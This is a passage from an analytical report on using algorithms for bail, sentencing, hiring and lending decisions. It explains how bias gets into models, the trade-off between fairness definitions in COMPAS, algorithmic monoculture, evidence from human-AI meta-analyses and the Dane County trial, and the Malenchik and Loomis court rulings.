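| **The reasons can be listed in advance** | Write them into the rule and automate it, such as a late fee that the office waives for anyone in hospital | Use a detailed rule or checklist, and test whether a person or a machine applies it better |
| **The reasons cannot be listed in advance** | Automate ordinary cases, and let anyone who objects explain why to an official with the power to depart from the rule | Have a person hear the case, decide and give reasons, as in most serious sentencing |

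A decision can move from one category to another. If officials keep granting exceptions for the same reason, such as a medical emergency, the institution can add that reason to the rule. Later applicants then get the exception without having to persuade anyone.

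## Checking for bias, and for what scale does to it

Some of an institution's decisions will be wrong however much discretion it keeps, and the mistakes may fall mostly on one group of people. The fifth premise is that the machine's remaining errors are no more unfair or widespread than the human errors they replace. A faulty product can do more widespread harm than a prejudiced manager in one office, because it can affect every employer that buys it.

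### How bias gets into a model

Solove and Matsumi warn that bias often persists in models. One reason is that the records models learn from can be wrong in a consistent direction. Suppose courts release 1,000 defendants in each of two neighbourhoods, and 400 in each go on to commit another crime. The police patrol one neighbourhood heavily and arrest half of these offenders there, but only a quarter in the other. The records then show reoffending rates of 20 and 10 per cent, and a model trained on them will rate people from the first neighbourhood as twice as risky. A validation study would not expose the mistake, because it would test the model against the same arrests. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore have more confidence in studies of outcomes that depend less on policing, such as missed hearings.

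The choice of which outcome to predict can introduce bias even when the records are accurate. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a data-entry firm that could judge its workers by how much they enter or by how many hours they work. If women work shorter hours because of duties at home, judging by hours makes them look less productive.

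The builders also choose which facts to collect. An employer might look up the rankings of four-year colleges but not of two-year colleges, which black students attend at relatively higher rates. Another might record which school applicants went to but not how well they did there, so someone who excelled at a poor school looks the same as her classmates. In both cases the remedy is to collect more information.

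Deleting race and sex from the data is not enough to prevent bias, because other facts can stand in for them. American neighbourhoods and schools are still highly segregated, so a postcode or the name of a school reveals a good deal about race. Even age reveals something about race, because black defendants in American criminal data tend to be younger than white ones. This can affect risk scores, since risk tools usually rate younger people as riskier.

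Deleting the trait can also stop a model from correcting a bias in its data. Suppose teachers' recommendation letters understate the ability of black pupils, so that a black pupil whose letter scores 7 out of 10 does as well at college as a white pupil whose letter scores 8. A model that knows each pupil's race can learn this from earlier pupils' college grades and adjust for it, while a model that doesn't will treat every 7 alike. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that discrimination law often tries to stop decision-makers from considering race at all. Ignoring sex can do similar harm, because a model that treats women like men may overestimate how likely women are to reoffend.

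### Two definitions of fairness

The best-known dispute about bias in a score concerns COMPAS, the commercial tool that online volunteers nearly matched at predicting reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black people as higher risk much more often than white people. The developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), replied that black and white defendants with the same rating reoffended at similar rates, which can be true even if ProPublica's finding is also true.

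Northpointe defended predictive parity, which requires that flagged people reoffend at the same rate in every group. ProPublica complained about the false positive rate, which is the share of non-reoffenders the tool flags. A tool has equalized odds if its false positive rate and the share of reoffenders it flags are both the same in every group.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 defendants have reoffending rates of 50 and 20 per cent. In both groups, 60 per cent of the people the tool flags reoffend, and the tool flags 60 per cent of the reoffenders.

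| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged, do not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| Not flagged, reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| Not flagged, do not reoffend | 300 | 720 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
| Share of reoffenders flagged | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500, or 40% | 80 of 800, or 10% |

The tool satisfies Northpointe's definition, but among people who will not reoffend, members of group A are four times as likely to be flagged as other people.

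Better software would not remove this conflict. Let *p* be a group's reoffending rate, *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend, and *r* the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags. The tool correctly flags *pr* of the group and wrongly flags *pr*(1 − *v*)/*v*. Dividing the second figure by 1 − *p*, the share who do not reoffend, gives

false positive rate = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [*r*(1 − *v*)/*v*]

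If *v* and *r* are the same in both groups, the second bracket is the same too, so the false positive rates can match only if the groups have the same reoffending rate. (The exceptions are a tool that never flags anyone wrongly and a tool that never catches a reoffender.)

This formula applies to human judges as well as computers. A judge with the same *v* and *r* for both groups would have the same unequal false positive rates, although probably nobody would have calculated them. The conflict is therefore no reason to prefer a judge to a model.

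A court that wanted equal false positive rates could raise the threshold for group A. It might then flag 150 reoffenders and 50 other people in that group, which would lower the group's false positive rate to 10 per cent. But it would miss 350 reoffenders instead of 200. It would also treat two people with the same risk differently because of their group, which the law may forbid.

So people have to choose which inequality to accept, and the choice should depend on what happens to those the tool flags. If the court jails them, a false positive is very serious, and there is a strong case for not letting one group suffer far more false positives than another. If the court only texts them a reminder, a false positive does almost no harm, and it matters more whether the tool misses people in one group who need the reminder.

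A vendor who claims that a tool is fair should say which definition of fairness it meets. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 11 studies in which pretrial tools generally predicted about equally well across racial groups, though three found worse predictions for defendants of colour. The review relied on predictive parity, and its results might have been different under equalized odds, which studies report less often.

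### When everyone uses the same system

If five employers each wrongly reject a well-qualified applicant 20 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all five will reject her 0.032 per cent of the time (0.2⁵). If they instead share one system that has the same error rate and gives all five the same answer, they will all reject her 20 per cent of the time.

Among 10,000 such applicants, about 3 would be rejected everywhere in the first case and 2,000 in the second. The total number of wrong rejections is 10,000 either way, but the shared system rejects the same 2,000 applicants five times each. An audit of any single employer would not show this difference, because the employer's error rate is the same in both cases.

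Researchers call this an algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. Employers can lose from it too. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can lower the average quality of decisions, even when it is more accurate than each employer's own method.

Suppose two employers, one after the other, each hire one of three applicants, one of whom is much the best. Every hiring method ranks her either first or, by mistake, last. If both employers use the same algorithm and it ranks her correctly 80 per cent of the time, she is left without a job the other 20 per cent, because both see the same ranking. If each employer uses its own method, and the methods are right only 75 per cent of the time but err independently, both employers overlook her in 6.25 per cent of cases.

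In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed measuring the problem by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share we would expect if the failures were independent. A result of 1 means no more overlap than chance would produce. For the five employers with a shared system, the result is 20% divided by 0.032%, or 625.

In their experiments, models that learned from the same data generally failed the same people more often than models that learned from separate samples. The error rates were nearly identical, so a buyer who looked only at accuracy would not notice. The overlap in failures was also greater for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit by race can miss it. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects. In the tests with images, it produced less overlap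 than training each model from scratch.

Real job applications show some of the same pattern. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics, a company that screens applicants by how they play online games. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10 per cent got no recommendation from the company's models. If the decisions had been independent, at the average rejection rate of 42 per cent, roughly 3 per cent would have got none. Few applicants were scored by exactly the same model at two employers, but pymetrics reused their game results for 330 days, so different models scored the same performance.

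Some of these people may have been weak candidates. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of quality, so they could not rule this out. They compare their result with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to large American companies. In that experiment, applicants were rejected by every company they applied to about as often as they would have been if the companies had decided independently. But the researchers had designed the applications to be equally appealing, which removes one of the main reasons separate employers would reject the same person.

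The simulation in the pymetrics study is more informative. Bommasani and colleagues ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models, and even the least successful applicant got recommendations from 52 of them. But applicants who applied only for positions that attracted similar applicants would have needed about 25 applications to be 99.9 per cent sure of a recommendation, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

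Buying from different vendors may not solve the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that some applicants fail with every language model. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, asked ten language models from different developers to choose between two invented candidates for a job. In 17.3 per cent of cases, at least nine of the ten models usually rejected the candidate the researchers were tracking. The figure was 5.6 per cent for the same models before post-training, when developers turn a program that continues text into a useful assistant.

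Most of the extra agreement appears to have come from the models' better judgment of qualifications. Each candidate also faced the same rival every time, so some lost with every model because the rival was stronger. The effect of age is harder to excuse, because the older and younger versions of each candidate had the same qualifications. About 20 per cent of candidates aged 45 or over were rejected by nearly all the models, compared with 14.5 per cent of those aged 35 or under. All the models were small enough to run on a single chip, so larger commercial systems may behave differently.

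In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan think that critics exaggerate the danger of exclusion. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper with Kleinberg. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will end up without one whether or not the employers share a ranking, though the ranking changes who those ten are. An applicant whom the first employer rejects may become the second employer's top choice once the people ranked above her have found jobs. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes earlier research in which a shared algorithm could make employers worse off but applicants better off on average.

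Hedden and Raghavan are right about the number of jobs. Their argument shows that the example of the five employers depends on each one accepting everyone its system approves, which is more realistic for a first screening or a loan than for a final job offer. A bank that wrongly refuses a good borrower does not have to lend the money to someone else, so if every bank makes the same mistake, fewer people may get loans. Even when the number of jobs is fixed, it matters whether the same people miss out every time, because long unemployment does far more damage than one rejection.

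### Inspecting a model and inspecting a mind

In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Sunstein and colleagues argue that discrimination should be easier to prove when a model makes the decision. A manager can lie about why he rejected someone, or may not know why. With a model, an investigator can change details in a person's file and run it again to see whether the decision changes. She can also check what outcome the model was trained to predict, and calculate how much the builders' choices of outcome and data each contributed to a gap between groups.

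The pymetrics study is good evidence for this view. The researchers ran 495 models on the same 939 people, and nobody could ask that many hiring managers to assess them all. They could do this only because the company gave them access, and they worry that their findings may discourage other companies from doing the same. Even with that access, they did not know the race of about 60 per cent of the applicants.

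Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without proper safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. They want the law to require developers to store the components of their systems and make them available for examination. For a full audit, an investigator needs:

- the training data, with a note of where it came from
- the target, and the full list of inputs that the builders considered
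- a stored copy of the version in use, which she can run on altered cases
- every score and the decision that followed it, including overrides
- the race, sex and age of the people concerned, which the institution can keep apart from the data it uses for decisions
- for a shared product, a way to link the same person's results across different clients

An employer that uses a general-purpose language model usually can't supply the first two items, because the developer keeps them. The employer can still test the model with altered applications, provided the developer doesn't replace it halfway through. If the audit finds a fault, the developer can correct it for every client at once.

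### Tests before and after adoption

The fifth premise is a comparison, so the institution should run these tests on its present decisions as well as on the model wherever it can.

1. Check whether the target is recorded more thoroughly for some groups, for instance by comparing arrests with surveys of crime victims.
2. Try to predict race and sex from the inputs that remain after deleting them. If the predictions are good, the deletion achieved little.
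3. Fill in a table like the one for groups A and B, using the threshold that will apply in practice, and state in writing which inequality the institution accepts and why.
4. Change only the name or graduation date in several hundred files and count how many decisions change.
5. Ask the vendor who else uses the same model or the same data about applicants.

After adoption, the institution should repeat the third test with real outcomes and check each type of decision separately. American hiring guidelines use a four-fifths rule. A gap may justify an investigation if one group's selection rate is below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate and the difference is too large to be chance.

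Across all positions, the pymetrics models recommended 52.5 per cent of black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants. The ratio of 0.90 passes the four-fifths rule, and the company's own researchers had also found no problem in pooled figures. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, about one in ten positions failed the rule for black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of black applicants' applications. Pooling can hide such failures because a gap at one position may cancel out an opposite gap at another.

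The vendor, or a regulator with access to its data, should also count the people every client rejected and compare that number with the number expected if clients decided independently. If the excess is large, clients could have a person review a sample of rejected applications. They could also choose at random among borderline applicants, a remedy close to one the philosopher Kathleen Creel favours. Each client's choices would become slightly less consistent, but someone the shared model underrates would get a new chance with each application.

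## Testing whether people decide better with the machine's advice

Only the Better Together Argument needs the sixth premise, that people use the machine's advice well. Judges and managers can usually ignore a model's score, so even an accurate and unbiased model may not lead to better decisions.

### Augmentation and synergy

"Better together" can mean augmentation, where people with a machine do better than people alone, or synergy, where they do better than either people or the machine alone.

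Suppose an official and a machine separately decide the same 100 yes-or-no cases.

| | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both right | 60 |
| Only the machine right | 20 |
| Only the official right | 10 |
| Neither right | 10 |

The machine alone gets 80 cases right and the official alone gets 70. They disagree in 30 cases, and the machine is right in 20 of those and the official in 10. Suppose the official sees the machine's answers and accepts them in half of the disagreements, chosen at random. On average she will be right in 10 of the 20 cases and 5 of the 10, which, added to the 60 cases they both get right, makes 75. Her score would be 80 if she always accepted the machine's answer and 70 if she never did. If she follows the machine in any fixed share of disagreements, chosen at random, her average score will therefore be between 70 and 80, which is no better than the machine's.

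To do better, she has to tell good advice from bad. If she accepts 80 per cent of the machine's good corrections and resists 60 per cent of its bad ones, she scores 60 + 16 + 6, or 82.

Let *a* be the share of good corrections she accepts and *r* the share of bad ones she resists. Her score is 60 + 20*a* + 10*r*. She beats her own unaided score when 2*a* + *r* is greater than 1, so accepting just over half of the good corrections is enough, even if she also accepts every bad one. She beats the machine only when 2*a* + *r* is greater than 2. If she accepts 80 per cent of the good corrections, she must also resist more than 40 per cent of the bad ones.

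The result also depends on how much the machine's mistakes overlap with the official's. Suppose the machine still gets 80 right and the official 70, but she is right in only 2 of the 20 cases that the machine gets wrong. Both are then right in 68 cases, and only the machine is right in 12. If she is as good at judging advice as before, she scores 68 + 9.6 + 1.2, or 78.8, which is below the machine's 80. So a buyer cannot predict synergy from the accuracy of the machine and the staff alone.

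Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, model this overlap mathematically. They consider rules that combine the person's and the machine's answers according to how confident each is. They argue that if the mistakes overlap beyond a certain limit, no such rule can beat the better of the two, because the remaining disagreements are mostly cases where both are close to guessing. This is plausible, but the paper is inconsistent about whether greater accuracy raises or lowers the limit, so a buyer should not rely on its formula. The model also excludes discussions that lead to a new answer. Such discussions might correct some of the 10 cases that both got wrong, which choosing between their answers cannot do.

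### What the experiments found on average

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers about people working with generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators. Their 2024 meta-analysis mostly covered older kinds of AI.

| | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
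| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | *g* = 0.64 | *g* = 0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | *g* = −0.23 | *g* = −0.35 (from 171 effect sizes) |

An effect size is the result of one comparison, and a paper can contain several. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, adjusted slightly for experiments with few participants. It lets researchers combine results measured on different scales. Suppose benefits officers average 70 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10. A *g* of 0.53 would mean that officers with AI average 75.3 points. A *g* of −0.35 would mean that they average 3.5 points below whichever does better alone, the officers or the AI.

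Both meta-analyses therefore found augmentation on average, but not synergy. Guo and colleagues report that synergy did occur in about 30 per cent of cases in the 2024 analysis, where the combination beat both the person alone and the machine alone.

The two results for 2026 come from largely different evidence, because 451 experiments measured the benefit to people but only 54 measured the AI alone. The comparison with the better of people alone and the AI alone is also slightly too demanding, because researchers use the same experiment's results to pick the better one, and its score may be partly luck.

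Vaccaro and colleagues also looked for moderators, features of an experiment that go with larger or smaller effects. People gained a lot from AI when the AI alone was better than they were, but not when they were better than the AI. The AI was better mostly at making decisions, and about as good as people at creating things. Tong (2026) summarises the evidence similarly in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, reporting that people and AI together tend to do worse than the AI alone at decisions, but better than either alone at creating content. Bail, hiring and lending are all decisions, so they belong to the less promising group.

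Augmentation and synergy were greater when people and AI divided the work, such as by handling different parts of a task. This fits the earlier suggestion that a court might automate only some of its cases. The AI's explanations were associated with greater augmentation, but Vaccaro and colleagues report no such link with synergy. We would expect this if explanations make people accept more of the AI's advice, whether right or wrong. If the official in the example accepted 80 per cent of all the machine's corrections instead of half, her score would rise from 75 to 78, still below the machine's 80. These patterns are only suggestive, because the researchers ran many tests and the features often occur together.

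AI agents did nearly all the work for the 2026 analysis. They screened 15,495 records, read the promising papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and so did an AI model from a different developer. Its decisions matched the agents' 90 per cent of the time in screening and 83 per cent of the time in choosing which papers to include, and it found no wrong figures in the data from 30 papers. But even with no mistakes in a sample of 30, as many as one paper in ten overall could contain them, and two AI models may miss the same mistake.

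The analysis also has problems that human reviewers would face. It covers only peer-reviewed papers in English. Smaller experiments reported larger benefits to people, which can happen when small studies that find little benefit go unpublished. When the researchers removed unusual results, the two figures shrank to 0.45 and −0.20 but kept their signs. The 2024 analysis found the same pattern using conventional methods and almost entirely different studies, which is reassuring.

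A court or agency should still not expect its own results to match these averages, because they varied widely between experiments, and some experiments measured speed or creativity rather than correct decisions. The 2026 analysis also excludes simple predictive models, so it does not cover the kind of risk score that most American courts use.

### The Dane County trial

The best evidence about judges comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers ran what Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe as the first randomised trial of risk scores in real court decisions. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, the tool that adds up points for nine factors. Interim results appear in Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

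At a defendant's first hearing, the judge could demand cash bail or accept a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The tool rates the risks of missing court and committing a new crime on six-point scales, and separately flags a risk of violent crime. A fixed formula turns these ratings into a recommendation, accounting for factors such as the county's resources and tolerance for risk. The researchers had the recommendation for all 1,891 cases, but judges saw it only in a randomly chosen half.

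| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended it | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Cash bail overall | 238 (25%) | 243 (26%) |

Showing judges the score raised their agreement with its recommendation by 5.6 percentage points. Some decisions shifted towards cash bail and others away from it, so the overall rate of cash bail barely changed.

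The first column shows that how often staff agree with a tool can be a misleading measure of its influence. Judges' decisions matched this tool's advice 70 per cent of the time when they could not see it. Staff who agree with a tool in three-quarters of cases might therefore have made most of the same decisions without it.

To find out whether the decisions improved, the researchers had to deal with selective labels, since nobody knows how a defendant who had to post bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Random assignment solves this problem when comparing the two groups. Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each group. Judges who do not see the score give signature bonds to 600 defendants who then come to court, while judges who see it give them to 620 who do. We do not know how many defendants in each group would have come to court on a signature bond, but the numbers should be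 about equal because the groups were assigned at random. Seeing the score must therefore have spared about 20 people a needless demand for bail. Researchers can directly count the opposite error, in which a defendant receives a signature bond and misses court.

In the trial, the score did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions, whether the outcome measured was missed hearings, new crimes or new violent crimes. Neither false positives nor false negatives changed significantly. The judges changed some decisions to match the tool, but these changes apparently introduced about as many errors as they fixed.

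The tool's performance is harder to measure because it did not decide any cases alone. The researchers could see how defendants behaved when the tool recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond, but not how defendants would have behaved on a signature bond when the tool recommended one and the judge demanded cash bail. They therefore calculated the best and worst possible results for the tool, as in the earlier example of a court and a vendor's model.

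Even with this uncertainty, the tool alone would have made substantially more needless demands for bail than the judges did, without significantly fewer false negatives. Its overall error rate was significantly higher than theirs for violent crime, but the paper is inconsistent about whether the same was true for missed hearings.

The comparison also depends on how harmful each error is. For missed hearings, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judges did better than the tool if a needless demand for bail is at least 1.63 times as harmful as a missed hearing. Below that ratio, the evidence is inconclusive. None of the ratios they tried, from 0.01 to 100, clearly favoured the tool.

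The ratings may still have been good at telling defendants apart. The tool recommended cash bail in 36 per cent of cases, while judges who did not see it demanded cash bail in 25 per cent. A fair comparison of predictive skill would use the same rate for both. A less strict formula might have produced better recommendations from the same ratings. The trial is strong evidence against the recommendations the county used, but weaker evidence against the ratings behind them.

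The study has other limits. Judges who saw the score in half their cases may have learned what it takes into account and applied that knowledge to the other half, which would hide some of the score's benefit. The researchers used only first arrests to reduce this risk. They also counted cash bail as correct if the defendant would have misbehaved on a signature bond, even if bail would not have prevented it. These are interim results from one county using a simple tool.

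Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for cases where showing judges the score would help. They found that it did so only when the risks of missing court and of new crime were both fairly high and the tool had flagged a risk of violence. Showing the score only in those cases would have reduced the error rate for new crimes by about one percentage point. This resembles the New York finding that replacing mistaken judges' decisions worked best for defendants at the extremes of risk, although the benefit in Dane County was small and limited to high-risk defendants.

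### Which judges gain from overriding

A tool that makes no difference on average may still help some judges and hinder others. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied 62 judges who received cases at random and could override an algorithm's recommendations about pretrial release. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, some of the judges did better than the algorithm.

To find out why, Angelova and her co-authors searched the case reports for facts that the algorithm did not use, such as homelessness, an out-of-state address, aggravating circumstances and a pretrial officer's recommendation. When they added these facts to a model of the judges' decisions, it predicted the better judges' decisions more accurately and the worse judges' decisions less accurately. The better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence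 against an adult. The worse judges were more likely to jail defendants from out of state, although living out of state was a weak predictor of misconduct.

Information the algorithm lacks helps a judge decide better only if it is relevant and the judge gives it the right weight. A court could tell its judges that an out-of-state address is a poor reason to override, which would be easier than replacing either the judges or the algorithm.

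Letting only the successful judges override would be riskier. Suppose each of 62 judges overrides 20 times and has an even chance of being right each time. Three or four will probably be right at least 14 times by luck. A court should therefore check that a judge's success continues in later cases before giving that judge more freedom than the others.

### Do people defer too much or override too much?

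*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policy documents from around the world that give people a role in overseeing government algorithms. Green concludes that most evidence shows people cannot do this reliably.

Part of the reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. People may fail to act because the machine gave no alert, or follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. In London, for example, police officers who used live facial recognition thought its matches were correct three times as often as they were. Training can reduce this bias but not eliminate it, and explanations can lead people to trust wrong advice more.

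Green also argues that people usually make things worse when they override a machine. Judges in several American jurisdictions have often detained defendants whom a tool recommended for release, and have often treated black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

A score can also influence people who do not defer to it. In experiments that Green cites, judges, law students and members of the public gave more weight to risk, and less to other considerations, after seeing a risk assessment. This is a problem for the fourth premise as well as the sixth, because the judge may still have discretion but use it differently.

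Dyevre and Shahvaroughi are more reassuring about judges. They find no sign of over-reliance, because judges often override risk scores and the scores have had modest effects at most. In Virginia, a sentencing tool's influence declined over time. In one laboratory experiment they review, participants changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, people with advice predicted better than people without it but worse than the algorithm, so there was augmentation without synergy.

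The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because how often people override the machine does not show how well they choose which advice to reject. Suppose two officials face the 30 disagreements in the earlier example and each overrides the machine ten times. One rejects eight pieces of bad advice and two of good advice, and scores 86, six more than the machine. The other rejects two pieces of bad advice and eight of good advice, and scores 74, six less than the machine.

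Dyevre and Shahvaroughi are probably right that American judges do not simply follow risk scores. A judge has the defendant's file, a hearing and the authority to disagree. A police officer checking a facial recognition match may have little evidence besides the two pictures, so officers and caseworkers may not be as independent as judges.

Green also has reason to doubt the quality of overrides, but detaining someone against a tool's recommendation is not necessarily a mistake. In Dane County, judges who saw the recommendation departed from it 232 times, and 162 of those times they were more lenient. Green acknowledges another exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child protection staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors.

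Checking a machine's advice can be harder than making the decision oneself, especially when the machine predicts better than the staff. Some experiments suggest that it helps to have people write down a provisional decision before they see the advice. Green proposes requiring agencies to produce evidence that human oversight works before they rely on it.

### How to run a trial with three arms

An institution can best get this evidence by comparing three groups of cases, or arms. In one arm officials decide alone, in another they decide with the machine's advice, and in the third the machine decides alone.

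1. Before the trial, agree what counts as a correct decision and how harmful each kind of error is. As in a comparison on past cases, also list the officials' other aims and set the machine's threshold so that it approves about as many people as they do.
2. Assign each case to an arm at random. If officials are likely to apply what they learn from the advice to cases where they do not see it, assign whole offices instead, though this requires a larger trial.
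3. Calculate the machine's answer in every case, including those where nobody will see it. Do not tell the people concerned whether an official saw the advice, because this might affect their behaviour.
4. In half of the cases with advice, chosen at random, ask the official for a provisional decision first. This shows which advice changed a decision, and whether making a provisional decision leads to better results.
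5. Report false positives and false negatives separately, for each group of people and, where there are enough cases, for each official.

A small trial can easily miss a real benefit. If officials alone are right about 75 per cent of the time, and the institution can observe every outcome, it needs about 1,200 cases in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-percentage-point improvement, and about 7,500 for a two-point improvement. Dane County had about 945 cases in each group and could not observe every outcome, so its trial does not rule out a small benefit.

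A court may not be able to let a machine decide bail alone, even in an experiment. It can still compare judges' decisions with and without the machine's advice, then calculate the best and worst possible results for the machine alone, as Ben-Michael and colleagues did. For less serious decisions, such as who gets a text reminder, an institution can usually test all three arrangements.

| Result | What the institution should do |
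|---|---|
| Officials with advice beat both officials alone and the machine alone | Use the advice and keep the officials, because there is synergy |
| Officials with advice beat officials alone, but not the machine alone | Keep the officials only if they add something the trial did not measure, such as a fair hearing |
| Officials do about equally well with and without advice | Do not pay for the advice, unless a further trial confirms that it helps in particular cases |
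| Officials do worse with advice | Withdraw the advice, even if the machine is accurate |

An institution that adopts the advice should keep withholding it in a small random share of cases. Officials may come to trust the machine more over time or lose some of their own skill, and without these cases the institution could not tell whether the advice was still helping.

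## Risk scores in sentencing and parole

Courts in many American states were using risk scores at sentencing before anyone had run a trial like Dane County's. When defendants objected, the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin approved the practice, reasoning that judges consider the score but still decide the sentence. Solove and Matsumi cite both rulings as examples of the Better Together Argument.

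### Malenchik's score of 41

The Indiana Supreme Court's *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010) concerned a young man who pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. The local probation department had assessed him with the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), a questionnaire covering ten areas of life, including criminal record, work, family and friends. His score of 41 put him in the high-risk category. The trial judge mentioned the score twice and sentenced him to six years, two of them suspended.

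Malenchik argued that the questionnaire was unreliable and that counting a person's family troubles or poverty against him was discriminatory. He also complained that his lawyer had no chance to see the scoring sheets before the hearing. The court rejected these claims. It considered the research on such tools impressive, and pointed out that under state law, reports to judges already had to cover a defendant's family and economic status.

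But the court limited how judges may use a score. They may not treat it as an aggravating or mitigating circumstance, meaning a reason for a harsher or milder sentence, or use it to determine the sentence's length. They may use it to decide how the person serves the sentence, for example whether to suspend part of it or require treatment. The LSI-R's manual says the tool "was never designed to assist in establishing the just penalty". The Indiana Office of Court Services' *J.S. v. State* (2010) summarises another case the court decided on the same day, in which the defendant instead wanted his relatively low score to count in his favour. Under the new rule, a low score is not a mitigating circumstance.

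A risk score can affect how long someone is locked up even if it influences only how they serve their sentence, such as how much of it is suspended. Before any credit for good behaviour, a six-year sentence means four years in prison if two years are suspended and six if none are.

The LSI-R also depends on human judgment. For example, the probation officer must decide whether someone has "some room for improvement" in parts of his life. Two officers could disagree about the same person, so the score may contain some of the noise that advocates hope to remove.

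### Loomis and the bar charts

*Algorithms and Autonomy* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) recounts the case of Eric Loomis. In February 2013, Michael Vang fired two shotgun blasts at a house in La Crosse, Wisconsin, from a stolen car. He and Loomis then crashed the car into a snowbank and ran. Loomis said he had joined Vang only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving the car without the owner's consent. The prosecution dropped three more serious charges, but the plea agreement still let the judge consider them.

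The judge received a report on Loomis that included his COMPAS results. Bar charts showed his risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending on a scale of one to ten, and all three scores were high. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The prosecutor nevertheless asked the judge to use them in choosing the sentence. The judge ruled out probation because the crime was serious and because Loomis's record and the risk tools suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". Loomis got six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

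In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued before the Wisconsin Supreme Court that the use of a risk score at his sentencing violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, in three ways.

Loomis said that he could not check the score's accuracy because the developer treated its formula as a trade secret. The court replied that he could check the 21 questions and answers about his history, such as his 12 previous arrests, and could argue that other facts made the score wrong. This only partly addresses his objection, because if the formula gave arrests twice the weight they deserved, he could confirm every answer and still not find the mistake.

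He also claimed a right to an individual sentence, but COMPAS compares a defendant with a group. Wisconsin's corrections department acknowledges that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing on supervision will get a medium or high score for violence even if he has never been violent. The court expected judges to use discretion with such scores. It held that a score, considered alongside other factors, helps a judge reach an individual sentence, and said COMPAS has the potential to provide "more complete information". Solove and Matsumi quote that phrase as the court's holding, but the court was slightly more cautious than they suggest.

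Finally, Loomis objected that COMPAS takes sex into account, though the two sides disagreed about how it does so. The court answered that men and women reoffend at different rates, so leaving sex out would make the scores less accurate for both. The court also noted that Loomis had not claimed a violation of equal protection, the constitutional rule against unjustified differences in treatment, so the ruling does not settle whether using sex in this way violates that rule.

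Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's poor understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. At the hearing, the judges repeatedly asked how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The court had also refused a brief from the developer, which she called a mistake because the court "needed all the help it could get."

### The limits on using a score

The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, assessing whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, and setting the terms of that supervision. Judges may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether supervision would be safe. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

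These rules are hard to reconcile. A judge who diverts someone from prison because of a low score has used the score to decide whether that person goes to prison. Loomis's judge cited the risk tools when he ruled out probation, yet the court found that the score had not determined whether Loomis went to prison.

The court accepted the use of COMPAS because the judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without it. But a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so a court that insists the score made no difference gives up its reason for using one. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the rule by saying that judges may consider a score but not rely on it. Even as one of six considerations, though, a score can decide a close case.

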